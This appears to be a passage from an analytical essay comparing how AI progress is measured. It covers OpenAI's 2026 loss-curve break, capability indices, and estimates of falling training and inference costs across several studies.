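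Part of this shape could come from the measurement. OpenAI changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart may not correct for this. The new tokeniser has a larger vocabulary, which usually means fewer tokens and so a higher loss on each. That could hide some progress in the flat period and exaggerate the contrast with 2026. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, worries that the whole shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, though he notes that OpenAI calls the sample of code small. The small sample matters less for comparing models, because they were all tested on the same code and much of the error cancels when one model's loss is subtracted from another's.

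Anthropic's own loss curve, published on 4 December, is better evidence that something changed, because an artefact of OpenAI's tokeniser or code sample could not have affected it. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though the change is less clear, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was flat. Each company tested its models on its own code, so readers can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their levels.

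### Did two years of work arrive at once?

In *gw's Shortform*, forum commenter gw (2026) suggests an explanation for the break other than a sudden jump in the pace of research. gw notes that the break coincides with a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described as two years of research coming to fruition together. Many people also believed that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining during those two years. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the improvements it had saved up, and then quickly scaled up a few times using compute it hadn't been able to use well before. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, enough time for another large training run, which usually takes three to four months.

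gw doesn't claim to know that this is what happened, but calls it the null hypothesis to beat and faults METR for leaving it out. It does fit the flat stretch well. It also changes what the two slopes mean. METR's lines imply a fall of about 0.07 nats from late 2022 to the break and another 0.12 from the break to November 2026, or about 0.05 a year over the whole period. If delayed work explains the break, this average is a better guide to the underlying pace than either 0.022 or 0.156, and the curve should flatten again once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

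If AI systems are now speeding up research, as METR found at Anthropic, the steep slope should continue or get steeper. The data cover less than a year after the break, which is too short to tell which of the two explanations is right, and both could be partly right.

### Why a loss curve is not a rate of algorithmic progress

Even if the break is real and permanent, the curve doesn't reveal how much more efficient training became. As with test scores, the analyst has to subtract the growth of compute, γ. If a tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by s, the rate of algorithmic progress in OOMs a year is:

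g = (yearly fall in loss)/s − γ

OpenAI has published neither s nor γ. The table shows what the recent fall of 0.156 a year would imply for a few invented values.

| Growth in compute per year | Efficiency factor per year if s = 0.05 | Efficiency factor per year if s = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 260 | 7.3 |
| 10-fold | 130 | 3.6 |
| 100-fold | 13 | 0.36 |

Growth of 100-fold a year could not last, but a company that had held back its pretraining for two years might manage one such jump. If it did, then with the larger value of s, the increase in compute would more than explain the fall, and training would have become less efficient. The same curve is therefore compatible with either very rapid algorithmic progress or none.

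The earlier slope has the same ambiguity. If s is 0.05, a fall of 0.022 a year amounts to 0.44 OOMs of effective compute a year, which is less than what fivefold growth in physical compute would have supplied by itself. The likely explanation is that OpenAI put little extra compute into pretraining, as gw says, and invested in reasoning instead. The literal reading, that its methods got worse from 2022 to 2025, is much less likely.

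Raschka says he would love to see the same chart with training FLOP on the x-axis. Outsiders could only estimate those figures, and Kaplan has warned that such estimates for Claude models are typically too high. So OpenAI would have to disclose the training compute for each model on its chart, and preferably also the loss that its previous recipe would have reached with the same compute.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

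In his reply to Pachocki on 4 December, Kaplan discussed loss alongside Anthropic's version of the ECI. Anthropic's index uses the same statistical method as the original but adds many internal benchmarks. According to *Epoch AI*, a third-party page about the organisation, scores on the two indices are not directly comparable because few benchmarks link the internal data to the public data.

The figures below come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post. The losses are approximate.

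| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Loss and task score can rank models in opposite orders, since GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss in the table but scores 12 points below o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show a smaller difference, scoring 130, 133 and 140 with nearly equal losses.

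Kaplan also objects that a company can shift its loss by changing how it arranges training or formats the test. He raises this as a problem for safety limits, but it applies just as much to estimates of progress, especially now that a published loss can affect a company's reputation.

### Why the capability indices show no matching break

METR reports that neither the ECI nor its own METR Capability Index shows a break when OpenAI's loss began to fall faster in 2026, although such a large speed-up in base models would be expected to speed up test scores too. METR did find a speed-up on Anthropic's index, but it began months earlier and concerns another company. The indices had sped up in 2024, when OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in METR's task lengths also accelerated by 40% in October of that year.

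The figures for GPT-4.5 show roughly how large the mismatch is. It scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o on Anthropic's index, with a loss 0.028 lower. At that ratio, a fall in loss of 0.156 a year should add about 56 points a year, roughly twice the recent pace of Anthropic's own models.

On 5 December, METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggested an explanation in a research note, a format that METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports. As Techkoll describes it, a model's score depends on the quality of its base model and on how efficiently it uses additional output tokens, for instance to reason at length. The balance between the two has varied over time among OpenAI's models. Models can use output flexibly on both indices, so better use of tokens can raise scores while the loss stays the same.

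This explanation fits 2024 and 2025 well, when OpenAI's models learned to reason, but it fits 2026 less easily. For the indices to keep a steady pace while the loss fell several times faster, progress in using output tokens must have slowed at about the same time. That might happen if a company moved staff and compute from reasoning back to pretraining, but this is still a guess.

WeirdML V2, the one measure on which Epoch AI found no acceleration, gives METR's hypothesis some indirect support. It allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, so they are less able to improve their scores by producing more output. Epoch AI suggests a simpler explanation, that developers have not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at tasks like these. Running OpenAI's models from 2024 to 2026 with a tight cap on output would test METR's hypothesis more directly. If it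 is right, the scores should then follow the loss much more closely and show a break in early 2026.

### The same models at 1.2 and 250 times a year

We can use the figures from Kaplan's reply to calculate how far the two measures can diverge if we assume that GPT-4.5 was GPT-4o's recipe with ten times the compute. This assumption is invented, but under it, tenfold compute lowers loss by 0.028 and raises the index by 10 points. We also assume, for now, that o3 used the same training compute as GPT-4o.

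o3's loss is 0.002 lower than GPT-4o's, which equals 0.002/0.028 = 0.07 OOMs, or a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.2. o3 scores 22 points higher on the index, which equals 2.2 OOMs, or a gain of about 160. The models came out eleven months apart, so the yearly rates are 1.2 by loss and 250 by the index.

If GPT-4.5 had only three times GPT-4o's compute, the rate would be 1.09 times a year from the loss and 14 times a year from the index. In orders of magnitude, the rate from the index is about 31 times the rate from the loss under either assumption about GPT-4.5's compute. If the published losses are rounded to three decimals, the true difference between GPT-4o and o3 is between about 0.001 and 0.003, so the first calculation's rate from the loss would be between roughly 1.1 and 1.3 times a year.

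Neither rate is a good estimate for the field. GPT-4.5 probably gained less from its compute than it should have. If each tenfold increase in compute lowered loss by 0.028 nats, the fall in OpenAI's loss since February 2026 would amount to more than five orders of magnitude of effective compute a year, which is hard to believe. A better-run scale-up would have improved performance more, making both rates lower. GPT-4.5 also answers without reasoning at length, and the extra pretraining might have added more points in a model that does.

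The low rate still fairly describes the change in the base model, and it would be useful to someone studying pretraining recipes. It would badly mislead anyone trying to forecast how soon a smaller company could offer something as capable as o3. The high rate suits that purpose better, but it leaves out the compute used for o3's reasoning training. If that training had doubled the total compute, the rate would fall from 250 to about 120 times a year. o3 also writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, so part of its lead comes from computation that is repeated with each use and isn't counted in training compute.

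## Counting cost in operations, time or money

The unit of cost can change an estimated rate of progress as much as the measure of performance can. A formula for the price of running a task separates the parts:

chip time = F/(s × u)

price = m × c × F/(s × u)

F is the number of operations the task takes, s is the chip's top speed in operations per second, and u is the share of that speed the software achieves. c is the cost of running the chip for a second, and m is the seller's price divided by the seller's cost.

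A FLOP count measures only the number of arithmetic operations. Chip time also falls when better code uses more of the chip's peak speed, but it depends on what that peak speed is, so a comparison in hours works only if the chip stays the same. Price also depends on the cost of chip time, which varies with the chip market, and on the seller's profit margin.

### Three innovations in three units

FlashAttention saves time and money by using the chip's memory better. During training, however, it recalculates some intermediate values instead of storing them, so it performs slightly more operations than ordinary attention and looks slightly less efficient when cost is counted in FLOP.

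Training in 8-bit precision replaces 16-bit numbers with coarser ones. The number of operations hardly changes, but an H100 does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast, so time and cost can fall by up to half. Whether an analyst counts this as better software depends on how they rate the hardware. If they rate every chip at its fastest precision, they will credit the gain to the chip.

Mixture of experts does save operations, but time and money usually fall by less, because the chips still have to hold every expert in memory and pass tokens between them. Suppose a design needs a quarter of the operations but lowers the share of chip speed in use from 40% to 25%. It saves a factor of 4 in FLOP and 2.5 in chip time. (In the NanoGPT speedrun, operations and time fell almost together, but nothing guarantees that elsewhere.)

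### Splitting a price fall into three factors

Dividing one year's price by the next year's gives an identity:

yearly fall in price = A × H × M

A is the algorithmic factor, H is the fall in the cost of an operation at the chip's top speed (c/s), and M is the fall in the markup (m). In an invented example, the operations needed for a task halve, better code gets 1.25 times as many operations per second from the same chips, hardware gets 1.3 times cheaper, and the seller lowers its price from 2 times its cost to 1.6 times. The price of the task falls by a factor of 2 × 1.25 × 1.3 × 1.25, or about 4. Dividing out hardware (H = 1.3) and markup (M = 1.25) leaves A = 2.5. This is larger than the twofold fall in operations because A also includes the better use of the chips.

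Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated these factors for the cost of running models. They recovered price lists covering April 2024 to November 2025 from the Internet Archive and took the lowest available prices for each model. Epoch AI had recorded how many tokens the models used on three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified (programming). They multiplied these token counts by the prices to get the cost of one run through a benchmark, so a model with a low price per token can still be expensive if it uses many tokens.

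For each benchmark, they fitted:

ln(price) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score) + β₂ · t

The logit of a score Y is ln(Y/(1 − Y)), which stretches the scale near 0 and 100%. At a fixed score, the price falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) each year. The main sample includes only models on the price-performance frontier, so it excludes any model that an earlier one beat on both score and price.

| Benchmark and sample | Yearly fall in price (90% interval) | After dividing by hardware |
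|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, frontier | 5.3 (2.4–11.5) | 3.7 |
| GPQA Diamond, open models on the frontier | 4.6 (2.2–9.6) | 3.2 |
| GPQA Diamond, every open model | 1.2 (0.6–2.4) | 0.85 |
| AIME, frontier | 11.7 (5.3–25.9) | 8.2 |
| AIME, open models on the frontier | 4.7 (1.9–11.3) | 3.3 |
| AIME, every open model | 2.7 (1.4–5.2) | 1.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified, frontier | 4.7 (0.7–32.2) | 3.3 |

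They summarise the frontier rows as a fall in price of 5 to 10 times a year. To remove the effect of profit margins, they keep only open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Many companies can sell access to the same open model, so competition should push its price towards the cost of running it. MIRI's *Observations About LLM Inference Pricing* uses the same reasoning, but notes that one provider charges different prices for models of the same size. Dividing the open-model trend by the fall in hardware prices leaves a fall of about 3 times a year attributable to algorithms.

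For GPQA Diamond, the identity is 5.3 ≈ 3.2 × 1.43 × 1.15, and for AIME it is 11.7 ≈ 3.3 × 1.43 × 2.5. The algorithmic factors (3.2 and 3.3) are close, but the market factor is far larger for mathematics (2.5, compared with 1.15). The market factor is whatever the other two factors leave unexplained, so it would also include the effect of any faster technical progress at closed companies than among open developers.

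The hardware factor of 1.43 seems to be a mistake. It corresponds to costs falling 30% a year, but the Epoch AI analysis it comes from is titled *Performance per dollar improves around 30% each year*, which means a factor of 1.3. Using 1.3 raises the algorithmic factor to about 3.5.

A bigger uncertainty about hardware could lower the estimate. Memory and communication between chips often limit how fast a model runs, so a price per FLOP may miss part of what newer chips offer. A headline in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* from November 2026 says the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, a difference of a factor of about 1.8. If hardware in 2024 and 2025 had improved by that extra factor at no extra cost, algorithms would account for an improvement of only about 2 times a year.

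The choice of sample matters even more. Across all open models, the price of a given GPQA score fell more slowly than hardware prices did, so algorithms appear to have got slightly worse. Gundlach and colleagues explain that many developers were aiming for something else, such as speed. That explanation is reasonable, but it means the estimate of 3 times a year describes the best offers on the market, not typical practice. The rate also depends on the score. In the full set of models, prices fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of GPQA scores and 1.7-fold in the lowest.

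### Is it distillation?

In distillation, a small model learns from a larger one, called the teacher. As developers spend more to train larger teachers, the small model needed to reach a given score can become cheaper to run, without any new idea about how to train or run models. Distillation could therefore explain much of the factor of 3. Neither step in the calculation removes its effect, because open developers distil their models too.

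Gundlach and colleagues define algorithmic progress to include distillation, along with better data and mixture of experts. How much this choice matters depends on how easily training compute can replace running compute. Tadepalli cites an estimate that developers can cut the compute for running a model about tenfold by using 10 to 100 times as much for training. At that rate, fivefold yearly growth in training compute could by itself cut running costs by a factor of 2.2 to 5 a year if developers used all the growth for this purpose. They also use it to pursue new capabilities, but the possible effect is as large as the whole estimate of algorithmic progress. The broad definition suits customers, who care only that the model is cheaper. Predicting what would happen if training budgets stopped growing requires a narrower definition, which would probably give a lower rate.

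### Why Epoch AI gets thirteen times a year

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. They tracked the cheapest way to reach various scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games such as chess. Costs fell 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics and 7- to 10-fold in games. Roodman's full report, *The plunging price of thought* (2026), gives 13-fold as the annual rate since 2023, and coarser evidence suggests a similar pace back to 2021.

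The factor of 13 measures the fall in price, which also reflects changes in hardware and profit margins, so it is comparable to the 5 to 10 in *The Price of Progress*, not the 3. Dividing it by the hardware factor leaves 9 or 10. If algorithms contributed a factor of only 3 to 3.5, the market factor would have to be about 2.8 every year, and the markup on a given level of ability would shrink 22-fold over three years. That is hard to believe as an average, so differences in the period, the benchmarks and the technical progress of closed companies probably explain part of the gap.

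Margins do seem to matter just after a company first reaches a new level. Costs fall 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium before competitors catch up. After the hardware adjustment, the later rate is 3.3- to 3.6-fold a year, close to the estimate from open models. One would expect this match once competition has removed most of the premium, though it could be a coincidence.

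Their most striking example is a 725-fold fall in the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, from 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna just under 18 months later. OpenAI announced Luna in June 2026 and cut its price by 80% on 30 July, and the 18-month interval fits the July date better. If the example uses the reduced price, a factor of 5 in the 725 came from cutting the price of an existing model.

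Moyo (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 costs amid AI price war* that OpenAI said it was passing on efficiency gains. The day before, OpenAI had announced a 20% lower cost of serving models and at least 15% more efficient token generation, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI突然宣布：GPT-5.6大幅降价，2折起售* (江, 2026). Together these gains amount to a factor of about 1.4. Luna may have benefited from other savings, but competition was also strong. Woolf (2026) points out in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* that Luna would have lost to DeepSeek V4 Pro on OpenAI's own chart without the price cut.

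An older Epoch AI estimate put the fall in cost at 9 to 900 times a year, depending on the benchmark and score, but it used prices per token, which don't reflect how many tokens a model needs. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, also older, gives roughly 5 to 10 times a year for a given capability. It warns that the fall may slow, because a model with too few parameters probably can't have the capability.

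### Which price?

A model's posted price consists of several separate rates. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1, it kept Fable 5's prices for input and output text but charged 75% less for rereading stored text. A coding agent rereads the whole conversation at every step, so Woolf estimates that the change made the model 70 to 75% cheaper to use. An index of input and output prices would not have changed. *The Price of Progress* has a related weakness, because its data contain no past prices for stored text, and rereading that text accounts for much of the cost of running SWE-bench Verified.

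Economists usually measure price falls by following the same product over time, which misses most of the change in a market where new models replace old ones. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. Over 2025 and 2026, the price of an unchanged model fell by a factor of only 1.1 a year. Adjusted for quality, prices fell by a factor of 2.1 a year, but the price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models use many more tokens.

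Zhu's quality-adjusted rate is probably so far below 13 because the index covers prices across the market, while Roodman and Bye look for the cheapest model that reaches a score. Zhu's rate is also sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Leaving out those with suspected leaks of test questions barely changes the ranking of models but changes the yearly factor by 1.6, more than the hardware adjustment in *The Price of Progress*.

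The cost of running the best available model can also rise while the price of reaching a fixed score falls. Gundlach and colleagues found that this cost rose 3- to 18-fold a year on their benchmarks. Among frontier models on GPQA Diamond, holding cost fixed roughly halves the yearly improvement in scores, from 1.30 to 0.68 on the logit scale.

### Cheaper to train or cheaper to run

A model that processes T tokens for its users needs about this much compute over its lifetime:

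total compute = 6ND + 2NT

The first term is the compute for training and the second is the compute for use. A small model trained on far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends takes more compute to train, but less to use, than the model that reaches the same loss with the least training compute. The table adds the compute for use to the earlier comparison between that model and one like Llama 3 8B.

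| | Least training compute | Overtrained |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 34 billion | 8 billion |
| Training tokens | 0.64 trillion | 15 trillion |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 1.3 × 10^23 | 7.2 × 10^23 |
| Compute per token in use (FLOP) | 6.8 × 10^10 | 1.6 × 10^10 |

Overtraining the model takes 5.5 times as much training compute but cuts the compute needed to run it by a factor of 4.3. It saves compute overall only after about 11 trillion tokens of use. A popular commercial model can easily pass that point, but a research model may never reach it.

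Reasoning training can instead produce a model that takes less compute to train but costs more to run, as with the newer of the two Qwen models in Scher's data. A mixture-of-experts design can lower both training compute and running cost because it uses fewer operations per token. In the GPQA data, mixture-of-experts models make up much of the open frontier at moderate and high prices, while dense models remain the best value at the lowest scores. Gundlach and colleagues warn against crediting the design for this, because the mixture-of-experts models are often newer and have other improvements.

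### Averaging rates in different units

Tadepalli averages four estimates, expressed in natural logarithms, to get a single rate of efficiency progress for his simulations of AI speeding up its own development.

| Estimate | What it counts | Rate per year | Factor per year | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Price of Progress*, open models, GPQA Diamond | Price of use, net of hardware | 1.17 | 3.2 | 1/2 |
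| Ho and colleagues, language models | Training compute | 0.99 | 2.7 | 1/6 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, computer vision | Training compute | 0.92 | 2.5 | 1/6 |
| LSTM and transformer experiments, gains that don't depend on scale | Training compute | 0.09 | 1.1 | 1/6 |

The weighted average is 0.92, or 2.5 times a year. Tadepalli acknowledges that none of the four estimates is exactly the rate he needs. He gives the price estimate half the weight because it is the only one about the cost of use.

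The four logarithmic rates in the table can't be added, because they don't describe separate factors in one identity, as hardware and algorithms do. They can't be averaged either, because they don't estimate the same quantity. An estimate of efficiency in training can correct an error in an estimate of efficiency in use only if the two efficiencies move together, and overtraining moves them in opposite directions. The closeness of 3.2 to 2.7, which reassures Tadepalli, is weak evidence that they move together, because the interval around 3.2 runs from 1.5 to 6.8.

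The lowest estimate fits worst because it covers only the part of the measured gain that stays the same at every scale, a factor of 2.6 over eleven years, and leaves out gains from better data. Dropping it raises the average to 1.08, or a factor of 3 a year. In Tadepalli's model, progress can keep accelerating without new chips or researchers only if efficiency doubles more than once for each doubling of research input. His average gives 1.07 doublings, which rises to 1.26 without the lowest estimate and 1.36 with the price estimate alone.

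Distillation, by contrast, is a reason to lower the estimate. The model holds compute fixed, so savings that depend on ever larger training runs shouldn't count. If those savings made up a quarter of the 1.17, the price estimate alone would give 1.02.

The stated uncertainty doesn't reflect these disagreements, because Tadepalli averages the width of each source's interval and ignores the distance between the sources. The resulting range, 0.42 to 2.02, excludes the estimate of 0.09, which has a sixth of the weight. Running the simulation separately for each rate would show more clearly how much the answer depends on the choice of unit.
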